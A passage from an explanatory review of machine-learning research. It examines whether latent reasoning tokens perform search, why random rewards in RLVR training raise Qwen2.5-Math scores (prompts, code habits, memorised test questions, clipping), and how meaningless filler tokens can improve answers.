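| GSM8k-Aug, GPT-2 Small | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GSM8k-Aug, Llama-3.2-1B | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |

On both sets of category puzzles, the models' answers were practically always fixed before the first latent token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also replaced each of the six tokens with its average over many questions, which removes anything specific to the current question. Accuracy on the category puzzles changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

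This also changes how to interpret Hao and colleagues' evidence. They had reported that the first latent token puts most of its probability on one category and some on a second and third, and that the next token narrows this down, which looked like a search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the leading category is usually the model's final answer, so the model already had its answer before the narrowing.

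Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the models could still be searching while they read the question. On PrOntoQA, they may not need to search. At every fork in these puzzles, the right branch is the one with more branches of its own, so the question mentions it more often. Counting mentions is enough to solve every puzzle in the set, although nobody has shown that the models do this.

### One model that answers in three ways

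Early stopping doesn't explain why GPT-2 Small, if it doesn't need latent tokens, scores 98.0% after Coconut training and 76.0% without it.

The two models in that comparison differ in more than their latent tokens. The Coconut model was trained on worked solutions, which the other never saw, and it made 50 passes through the data instead of 25. So Dilgren and Wiegreffe, following a method by Cywiński and colleagues, trained each model to answer in three modes, selected by a marker in the prompt. A model's three modes share parameters and training data.

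| ProsQA accuracy by mode | No reasoning | Written | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 Small | 94.2% | 88.2% | 94.2% |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8% | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| CODI, GPT-2 Small | 79.8% | 72.6% | 80.0% |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.8% | 94.8% | 96.4% |

Answering immediately now scores within 0.4 points of latent reasoning. GPT-2 Small improved from 76.0% to 94.2% without using any latent tokens at test time. This is most of the original gain, which therefore comes from the training recipe.

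Latent tokens might still matter during training, even though the model can do without them afterwards, because practice in the latent mode could have taught it something that the direct mode then used. An ablation in Hao and colleagues' paper largely rules this out. When the staged training removed the written steps one by one and put nothing in their place, the model still reached 95.5% on ProsQA, compared with 97.0% for full Coconut and 76.7% for a model trained without reasoning. Accuracy was 96.6% with meaningless pause markers in the gaps, but 76.1% when the latent tokens were kept and the stages were skipped.

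So the improvement probably comes from gradually removing the written steps. A model that has learned to write out a solution, and is then trained with less and less of it, may learn to do the missing steps while reading the question. Training on worked solutions doesn't seem to be enough for GPT-2 Small. CODI also trains on them, but without removing steps in stages, and its three-mode version got only 79.8% when answering directly. This comparison is loose, because CODI differs from Coconut in other ways too.

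Hao and colleagues had noticed that these variants did well and suggested that computing capacity was not the bottleneck on such puzzles. They still described the search as a fundamental mechanism behind Coconut's improvement on ProsQA.

### Arithmetic, where the tokens matter

Averaging the latent tokens lowered the models' scores on GSM8k-Aug by 5.8 to 31.5 points, so here the tokens do carry information that the models use. Hao and colleagues' ablation supports this, since Coconut scored 34.1% on the arithmetic problems and a model given the staged training without latent tokens scored only 21.6%.

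Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read that information with the logit lens. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top readouts at three positions were, in order, 30, 40 and 70, the results of 10 × 3, 5 × 8 and 30 + 40. To check this across many problems, they searched the ten most likely words at each position for a complete correct solution in which the numbers used in each step appeared before its result.

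The researchers found a correct solution for 65% of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 Small answered correctly, or 93% if numbers could also come straight from the question. The other three models reached 65–71% under the looser rule. As a control, the researchers looked for five solutions borrowed from other problems of the same length, and found at least one only 2–8% of the time. They also found correct solutions for 24–36% of the problems the models got wrong.

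They then changed a number in the question and checked whether the readout changed accordingly. If a latent token holds the result of 22 − 5, the readout should go from 17 to 18 when the 22 becomes 23. In 93% of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 Small answered correctly, every step of a solution passed at least one of three such checks. In 67%, every step passed all three. This shows that the tokens track the steps, but not that the answer depends on them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe call their decoding evidence correlational, but they cite activation patching by Cywiński and colleagues, who found that a CODI model needs the intermediate results stored in its latent tokens.

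Nothing here looks like a search over alternatives. The models appear to work through one ordinary solution in compressed form.

Even on arithmetic, a model can need the latent tokens and still do little or no better with them than when it answers directly. In the three-mode models, latent reasoning beat direct answers by 5.9 points in one of four cases, and in the other three the difference was between −2.4 and +0.9. Written reasoning beat both in all four cases. Coconut's latent mode on GPT-2 Small scored 22.1%, compared with 33.1% when it was the only mode, so joint training may have kept the model from learning to use the tokens well.

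### Larger models, and chess

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, had already raised doubts by testing four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer multiple-choice exam questions using the reasoning it had produced for a different question. Swapping written reasoning changed 53–75% of the answers and cut accuracy sharply, while swapping latent tokens changed 8–23% and moved accuracy by at most 3.4 points.

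They concluded that latent tokens are placeholders. But they had trained these models to use latent tokens on PrOntoQA and then tested them on exam questions, so the models may never have learned to store anything relevant in the tokens. The models probably did not, since they need the tokens so little even on PrOntoQA.

Zhang and colleagues also argued that Coconut encourages shortcuts. When they trained a model on exam questions where the answer was C three-quarters of the time, the share of its wrong answers that were C rose from roughly 30% to 70%. A model trained with written reasoning might well have picked up the same habit, but they did not train one for comparison. In a second experiment, with misleading hints, they compared the latent stages with the first pass through the data, which used only written reasoning. The latent stages came later, so the model had also seen the hints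 more often by then.

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, July 2026), a chess study, has better controls. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, to explain a position in five written sections and choose a move, then replaced the first two sections with four latent tokens. Reinforcement learning that rewarded legal and strong moves raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61% on 100 test positions, but the model found the best move no more often than before. Kshirsagar then interfered with the latent tokens in five ways, in both the version from before reinforcement learning and the version from after it. Without interference, the later version scored 58% in this round.

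| What the four positions contained | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own latent tokens | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed average vector | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The whole 10-point gain remains when a fixed vector replaces the latent tokens, so the gain can't depend on what the tokens contain. The tokens also contain hardly any information about the board. Tokens computed for different boards had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

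The model does badly in the last row because zeros are unlike any input it saw in training. Someone who had ablated only with zeros would have wrongly concluded that the model depends almost completely on its latent reasoning.

This is one training run on one model, and the model still wrote three sections of explanation after the latent tokens. It may have done its useful reasoning in those sections. When Kshirsagar replaced a third section, legal moves dropped to 19%.

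Results on mathematics differ somewhat. Kshirsagar discusses a latent reasoning model called Switch, tested on problems that it had solved using its latent steps. Replacing the latent content with zeros reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, skipping the latent step reduced it by 19 points, and substituting random vectors reduced it by 9.5 points. The order is similar to that in chess, but here random vectors did reduce accuracy, which suggests that the latent content matters to some extent.

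### Models trained from scratch

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results don't cover models trained from scratch, such as the two-layer transformer that Zhu and colleagues trained on part of ProsQA. That transformer was nearly perfect with latent tokens. With written reasoning, the same network scored about 75% and a 12-layer one scored 83%. At the first step, the latent token's average attention score was 2.12 for statements about reachable categories and 0.04 for the rest. By the fourth step, the scores were 0.29 and 0.12, and most of the attention went to the correct path.

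That preference could have come from training on correct paths. But Zhu and colleagues also trained a version on categories picked at random from those the search should have reached. It performed as well as the original and distributed its latent tokens similarly.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) on the difference between the two groups. In that paper, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach tested both kinds of model by removing the latent tokens.

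| ProsQA accuracy | With latent tokens | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| From scratch, 2 layers | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| From scratch, 12 layers | 91.2% | 34.1% |

They also used the logit lens to track the models' predictions at each step. In fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer ranked highest from the start. In the two-layer model trained from scratch, the correct next category ranked highest at each intermediate step, and its wrong neighbours kept a substantial share of the probability.

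Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite this as confirming that models trained from scratch carry out a parallel breadth-first search. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues claim only that such models show signs of holding several options at once, which is closer to what they measured. The drop to 13.8% is hard to interpret, because guessing between the two answers offered would give 50%. Without its latent tokens, the model presumably often names neither answer, so some of the drop is the same kind of breakdown that zeros caused in chess. A model that can't tell which neighbour is right would also spread its probability over several.

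A sharper test would be to remove one branch from a latent token, by subtracting the vectors of the branch's categories, and check whether the model then fails only on questions whose answer lies along that branch. None of these studies did this.

It isn't clear why fine-tuned models turn out differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary text teaches a model to commit to one word in its last layers. When they fed an equal mixture of several words into a pretrained model, its predictions narrowed sharply near the output, while those of a copy with random parameters stayed spread out. That can't be the full explanation, because small models that learned to write out ProsQA solutions before switching to latent tokens still kept several options open.

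Training a network from scratch doesn't always make it use its latent tokens either. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared networks with about 15 million parameters each. With 2 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, accuracy averaged 96.0% with latent tokens and 30.9% without. With 12 layers and vectors of 320 numbers, it averaged 72.4% with latent tokens and 70.0% without, so the deep, narrow network hardly used them. This fits Zhu and colleagues' construction, where every category needs its own direction in the vector.

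The parallel search hypothesis is therefore plausible for small, wide transformers trained from scratch on graph puzzles, where the theory, the attention patterns and the loss of accuracy all support it. It does not explain the gain on ProsQA in the fine-tuned language models for which Hao and colleagues proposed it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining on ordinary text could differ from both, and these experiments did not include any such models.

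## Random rewards that improve mathematical reasoning

In the chess study, the gain remained when a fixed vector replaced the contents of the latent tokens. Other researchers replaced a language model's training reward with a coin toss, and the model still got much better at a mathematics test.

### How the training works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers questions that have known solutions. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026).

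The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of *G* answers to the same question, which receive rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. The advantage of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others each have −0.58. If all four answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

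When a coin toss decides the rewards, right and wrong answers both have an expected advantage of zero, so one would expect no improvement from training. This is true even for a good model, whose rewarded answers are mostly right, because its penalised answers are mostly right too.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

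| Which answers earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Answers with anything in the box for the final result | 13.8 |

The probability of a reward hardly affected the gain. Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points even when each answer had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rewarded. At that rate, with 64 questions per step and 16 answers to each, only about one question per step gave the model anything to learn from.

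Llama and OLMo2 models, by contrast, gained little from random rewards or got worse, and OLMo2 improved substantially only with correct rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain depended on the test. On AIME 2025, a contest written after the model's training data had been collected, rewards that ignored correctness changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

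### Code without a computer

Shao and colleagues proposed that random rewards strengthen habits the model already has, such as writing Python code as part of a solution. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

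If accuracy had stayed the same both for answers with code and for answers without it, that shift would have raised the score by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. In a more direct test, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", and its score rose by 15 points. The same opening cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, which fits the idea that strengthening a habit helps only if the habit is good.

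Shao and colleagues also tried to block the habit of writing Python by refusing to reward any answer that contained it. Rewarding boxed answers then no longer helped. Rewarding wrong answers still helped on MATH-500 as much as before, so this gain did not depend on code. They suggested that training also strengthens other useful habits, such as not repeating text.

### Whether clipping strengthens the habit

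A random reward doesn't favour code, so something else in the training must. In 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. Their revised version of February 2026 attributes the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far training can move the model before it writes new answers. For each token, GRPO maximises

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A*)

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and ε is the clip ratio, 0.2 in these experiments. Training stops raising a rewarded token's probability once it is more than 1.2 times its original value, and stops lowering a penalised token's probability once it is less than 0.8 times its original value.

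| Probability when the model wrote the answer | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |

Suppose a token's probability starts at 0.02 and drifts up to 0.025. Further rewards no longer raise it, but penalties still lower it, so random rewards now push it down on average. A token that starts at 0.5 can rise by 0.1 before this happens, compared with 0.004 for the first token. It can still cross either the upper or lower limit, and random rewards then push it back towards the middle on average.

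A token that starts with a probability above about 0.83, like the one at 0.85, can't reach its upper limit, because no probability exceeds 1. It can still fall below its lower limit, where the average update raises its probability. Clipping therefore favours tokens that the model was already very likely to write.

If clipping causes the gain from random rewards, training without clipping should not help. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways and found no reliable improvement. However, two of these ways also reduced the number of updates by a factor of eight. The third simply switched clipping off, and its results varied widely, with some runs reaching high accuracy.

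In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same model, training questions and main settings, and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio does not settle whether clipping matters, because under random rewards the larger part averages out to zero and the correction need not. Random pushes add up in proportion to the square root of the number of updates, while steady ones add up in proportion to the number itself, so a steady push one-seventeenth as large would catch up after roughly 17², or about 290, updates.

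The runs without clipping are better evidence, and they show that the gain doesn't require clipping. Chen and colleagues did confirm part of the clipping account. Under random rewards, the model became more certain of its next tokens with clipping and less certain without it. But accuracy could rise with or without clipping, so growing certainty can't be the general reason for the gain.

### Memorised test questions

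*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the model had seen MATH-500 during its original training, and that random rewards help it recall the answers. To test this, the researchers gave models the first 60% of each question and let them continue. As a control, they used a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, which was too new to have been in the training data.

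| Model and test | Rest of the question reproduced exactly | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen probably could not have done this without memorising much of MATH-500. But memorisation may not have caused the gain, so Wu and colleagues also trained the model on questions that could not have leaked into its training data, which were long, randomly generated arithmetic expressions. Rewarding answers by how close they were to the true value improved the model steadily, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step calculations and none on ten-step ones.

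They concluded that contamination was the cause and ruled out the rival explanation that Qwen is good enough at mathematics to benefit from noise. But the new questions were also much harder for the model and unlike competition problems. If random rewards help only where a model is already strong, they would have failed on these questions as well. A closer control would be unpublished competition problems that are as easy for Qwen as MATH-500.

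What the model remembers is also unclear. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which would make a memorised answer wrong. When they retold a question with a different story, the model stopped writing code. Perhaps familiar wording triggers a memorised method, in which case contamination and the code habit are partly the same explanation.

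### A low starting score

The gain may also look large because the starting score was too low. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. In their experiments, random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

Evidence from other teams supports the point about evaluation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, not trained to hold conversations, and the official chat template (fixed text placed around each question) greatly lowers its score. Wu and colleagues found that most of its apparent gain from RLVR only restored the score it had without the template. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training, nearly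 as much as random rewards did.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a similar criticism of several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argued that before a trained model is said to reason better, it should at least outperform the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since those require no training. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of RLVR's gain outside the training domain is due to answer format. It describes an extra step in Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code for multiple-choice questions: if the extracted answer isn't a letter, the code searches the text for one. A score can therefore depend on how the software extracts an answer as well as on what the model worked out.

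A low starting score can't fully explain the gain, because random rewards still had to change the model so that it performed better with the template, and a coin toss contains no information about templates. But if most of the 21.4-point gain is recovery from a bad prompt, there is less need to look for a mechanism that improves reasoning.

### A circuit for recalling answers

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They proposed that random or otherwise uninformative rewards activate an "Anchor-Adapter circuit". In their account, layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a stored answer, and layers 21 onward adapt the model's internal representation so that the answer can reach the output.

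One clue came from perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. During training, the perplexity of the right answers to MATH-500 fell, while that of the full text, including the questions, rose. Yan and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was getting better at recalling answers but worse at modelling language. In Llama, both perplexities rose. These measurements came from training that rewarded wrong answers, which is not quite the same as random rewards.

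To study the circuit, they needed examples of memorised answers. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. This assumes that the new correct answers were memorised, but a model that had started to write more code, or had learned to cope with the template, would also get new questions right. In the later tests, the base model scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions, although by definition it had got them all wrong when they were selected. A different prompt or sampling method might explain this, but then the base model could answer many of these questions without the training.

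Yan and colleagues then copied activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy came back. Patching the MLPs restored much more than patching attention. Recovery was high from the early layers up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21, while in Llama it stayed very low throughout. This is good evidence that training changed something that affects Qwen's answers. It doesn't single out layers 18 to 20, since earlier layers worked about as well. (The drop at layer 21 might also just mean that the base model's later layers can't use the foreign activations.)

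The case for layers 18 to 20 relies on other measurements. Yan and colleagues compared leaked questions with "stable" ones, which they regard as solved by reasoning. The model's internal states for the two groups moved apart fastest in those layers, and a probe distinguished them best at layer 20. They also used the logit lens on one leaked question whose answer is 4. In a successful attempt, layer 19 gave an early signal for 4 and layer 23 strongly promoted it. In a failed attempt, the early signal was weaker, and the model answered 3 even though later layers still promoted 4.

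They tested the layers by giving some of the trained model's MLPs their old weights back.

| MLPs given their old weights | Leaked MATH-500 questions | Leaked MinervaMath questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 | 92% | 78% |
| Base model, for comparison | 78% | 50% |

Yan and colleagues concluded that layers 18 to 20 matter more, but they reset three layers in that case and only two in the other. The drops per layer hardly differ, at 4 points against 3 on MATH-500 and 5.3 against 5 on MinervaMath.

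Accuracy on the stable questions barely changed. However, the leaked questions were chosen because the model's success on them had depended on the training, so undoing part of the training anywhere might hurt them most. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that the circuit handles only memorised answers. The experiment lacked a control that reset three other layers. Yan and colleagues did compare layers in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, where layer 18 had the largest effect. Resetting layers 18 to 20 in that version cut accuracy on 38 leaked questions from 39.5% to 2.6%.

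Layers 18 to 22 were not sufficient either. When only these layers kept their new weights, the model solved 46% of the leaked MinervaMath questions, slightly fewer than the base model.

Yan and colleagues also scaled the activations of ten neurons in a layer up or down. In layer 18, this raised accuracy on leaked questions by up to 4.4% or lowered it by up to 3.8%. They had chosen these neurons partly because the words the neurons promote overlap with the right answer, so amplifying them could help whether the model remembers the answer or works it out. The scaling had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench, which counts somewhat against this objection.

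In a more selective test, they weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 only when a probe classified a question as leaked. The probe flagged 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions and none of the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. The intervention eliminated 19 of the 128 correct answers, so about 85% of the supposedly recalled answers remained correct.

Yan and colleagues treated MinervaMath as contaminated because the model's score rose so much, but Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of its questions, about one in 272, when given the first 60% of each. If resetting these layers matters as much on a test with almost no sign of memorisation, the layers may do something more general than recall answers.

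The model also improved slightly on the clean problems in LiveMathBench, and on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had, not to the circuit. Those two factors could also have contributed to the gain on MATH-500.

### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues proposed that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. If *n* of the *G* answers in a group are right, correct rewards would give these answers a combined lead over the group average of *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*, before the division by the standard deviation. Random rewards reduce this lead. Chen and colleagues call the reduction damage and show that

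expected damage = *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*

variance of the damage = *n*(*G* − *n*)/(4*G*)

With 16 answers, the expected damage is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. The variance falls from 1 to 0.44. This fits the paper's observation that training is steadier for stronger models.

It doesn't explain why those models *improve*. The expected damage equals the original lead, so random rewards erase that lead on average, however strong the model is. The formula is symmetric, so a model with 2 right answers out of 16 has the same expected damage as one with 14. Chen and colleagues add that, for models that are right more than half the time, a shrinking share of the damage comes from groups where rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded right ones, but this still describes a smaller loss rather than an improvement.

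Their experiments are more useful than the formula. They trained a distilled Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Ordinary Llama models get worse with random rewards, but this one rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps without clipping. Its training then became unstable and its accuracy collapsed. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. When they switched to harder training questions from past AIME contests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving, but the distilled Llama and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, still made early gains.

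The effect is therefore not unique to Qwen2.5-Math. Chen and colleagues also conclude that contamination doesn't explain it, but they acknowledge that both the original Llama and the model it learned from show contamination on MATH-500.

### The same answers and rewards for two models

If improvement depended only on a model's current performance, two models trained on exactly the same answers and rewards should gain about equally. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two saved copies of OLMo-2-7B. The earlier copy came from the end of pretraining, and the later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens, with more task-specific material. The test consisted of newly generated arithmetic word problems.

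Each copy wrote a set of answers, and the researchers assigned random rewards to the answers. They then trained each copy on each set, with 16 runs per combination.

| Answers written by | Copy trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, in points | Final accuracy in the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
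| Later copy | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from the same data, so the difference must come from the model being trained. Chen and colleagues' account may still explain part of the pattern, because both copies gained more from the later copy's answers, which were presumably better.

The best runs are misleading. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, while the average gain was 4.5. Picking that run also requires knowing the right answers, and random rewards were supposed to make those answers unnecessary.

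In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. They used a copy of the model taken further into the later stage, which started at 20.5% on the real test. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no evaluation in any run went above 23%. So at least some runs can improve a lot without real problems, as long as the prompt describes the kind of task.

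Mao and colleagues explain these results by *reachability*, the highest expected score that a model can attain from its current state within a given training budget:

Reach_B(θ) = sup E[*J*(𝒜_B(θ))], over all permitted training procedures 𝒜

Here θ is the starting model, *B* is the budget, and *J* is the score after training. The average result of training with random rewards gives a lower bound.

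That lower bound varied widely across twelve copies of the model from the later stage of training. The mean change from ordinary training with random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points for only three copies. The largest gain came from the copy 5 billion tokens into the stage, and four of its eight runs produced most of it. The model's underlying ability is unlikely to have risen and fallen so much within one stage of training.

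These experiments show that random rewards can help on problems whose answers the model can't have memorised, although the later training data may well have included similar problems. Yan and colleagues found no sign of memorisation in OLMo, so their circuit can't explain these gains either. But attributing the later copy's larger gain to higher reachability only restates that it can gain more, because reachability is a measurement, not a mechanism. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may just learn to produce its answers more reliably.

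### What the dispute has settled

Gupta and Joshi call the mechanism contested and point out that the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Still, it is clear that scores can rise a lot under random rewards, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B has memorised much of MATH-500, and that its starting score depends heavily on the prompt. The gain does not require clipping, and memorised test answers can't explain every case.

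Nobody has yet worked out how much of the 21.4-point gain comes from each of the bad prompt, the code habit and memorised material. An experiment could separate them better than existing ones do if it started from the best available prompt, tested on versions of MATH-500 with changed numbers and wording as well as the original, and compared many random seeds with and without clipping.

A new reward should have to beat a random one. *Spurious Rewards* recommends using such rewards as a control and testing several model families. Research on RLVR relies heavily on one family, Qwen. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, although some also trained others.

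### Old abilities or new ones

This case matters to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only brings out existing ones. Yue and colleagues raised the question in 2025, and Shao and colleagues present their results as evidence that it only brings out existing abilities. Random rewards do support that view of the gains they produce, because they contain no information about which answers are right. The model must already have had whatever it needed to find more right answers.

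Correct rewards may not work the same way as random rewards, even though they produce similar gains on MATH-500. In Shao and colleagues' runs, correct rewards first increased the use of code, then reduced it as the model became more accurate without code. Training with random rewards did not have this second phase.

The difference between correct and random rewards is larger on problems the model has not memorised. On the new arithmetic problems, Mao and colleagues' earlier OLMo copy went from 2.5% to an average of 82% with correct rewards and gained 4.3 points with random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after training with correct rewards on random calculations, did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. A model that had only learned to give its best existing answer more often should not be able to do that.

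Sixteen attempts are not many, though, and the untrained model might have matched the result with a thousand. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to chain together single calculations it could already do accurately. That would be a new ability if we judge the model by the finished calculation rather than by the individual steps.

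## Filler tokens: better answers after meaningless text

Some language models answer questions better when filler, meaningless text such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 50, comes between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it gives no hints, and the model's parameters stay fixed. Researchers compare the same model with and without filler, and in both cases it must answer immediately, without a chain of thought.

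In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, on small systems of equations. For example, if bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, what is 2cad − 29? (The answer is 129.) Each question also defined some irrelevant variables. Filler raised the model's accuracy from 31% to 61%.

### From no benefit to an untrained one

Earlier models did not benefit from filler tokens. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with dots. Accuracy did not rise on any of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and it fell slightly on some. Seven of the sets left little room for a gain, since even written reasoning added less than 5 points. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%,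 but dots had no effect.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that a transformer can learn to use meaningless dots to answer more accurately. They trained a small, 34-million-parameter model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. On lists of 12 items, its accuracy was 100% with dots and 66% without them, and 66% is close to guessing on this test.

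According to Brauer and colleagues, Greenblatt later found that several larger commercial models benefit without any such training. For instance, with 300 counting tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts.

Not all models have this ability. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had 13 models count to 100 before answering. On nested arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0%, while GLM-5 showed no clear gain.

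They also found that the gain can be overestimated. When they asked Opus 4.5 to write the filler itself, it wrote out some reasoning in 61% of its outputs. They discarded those outputs, but the remaining questions were probably easier than average, and the model scored 67%. It scored 57–58% when they prevented it from reasoning in words. They could not do this for Opus 4.6, so its apparent gain of 30 points is unreliable.

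### What a dot can compute

In each layer of a transformer, the computation at a token can use the previous layer's results only for that token and earlier ones. The model can therefore compute something from the question at a dot placed after it, and use the result at the answer position.

The task that Pfau and colleagues used shows how dots could help. The model must decide whether any three items sum to 00 when added digit by digit without carrying. The items 01, 10, 73 and 27 form six pairs, and the model can add a different pair at each dot in parallel. At one dot, it adds 73 and 27 to get 90. In the next layer, at the same dot, it searches for an item that brings 90 to 00 and finds 10. At the answer position, the model then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. Without dots, it has to do all these additions and searches at far fewer positions.

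Pfau and colleagues tested whether their network's dots held useful results. They took a network trained on lists of 14 items with 184 dots and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of them. A list of 14 items has 91 pairs, so about half the dots should be enough if each handles one pair. As a control, they repeated the test on an easier task that needs no dots, where 2% of the dots gave perfect accuracy.

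Dots add room for parallel work, but however many there are, a chain of dependent steps can't have more steps than the model has layers. This is because each dot is fixed in advance and carries nothing back to the first layer. When a model writes a reasoning step, the result of its last layer goes back in at the first layer, so the next step can use all the layers again. Trained latent tokens work the same way, and waiting gives the Sokoban player extra passes in a similar way.

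This also explains why filler before the question should not help. The activations at those filler tokens depend only on earlier text, so they are the same whatever the question is. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler placed before the question. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, repeating the word "pause" raised Opus 4.5's multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points when placed after the question and by 1.6 points when placed before it.

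### Adding tungsten and carbon

Brauer and colleagues studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, on four kinds of question.

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
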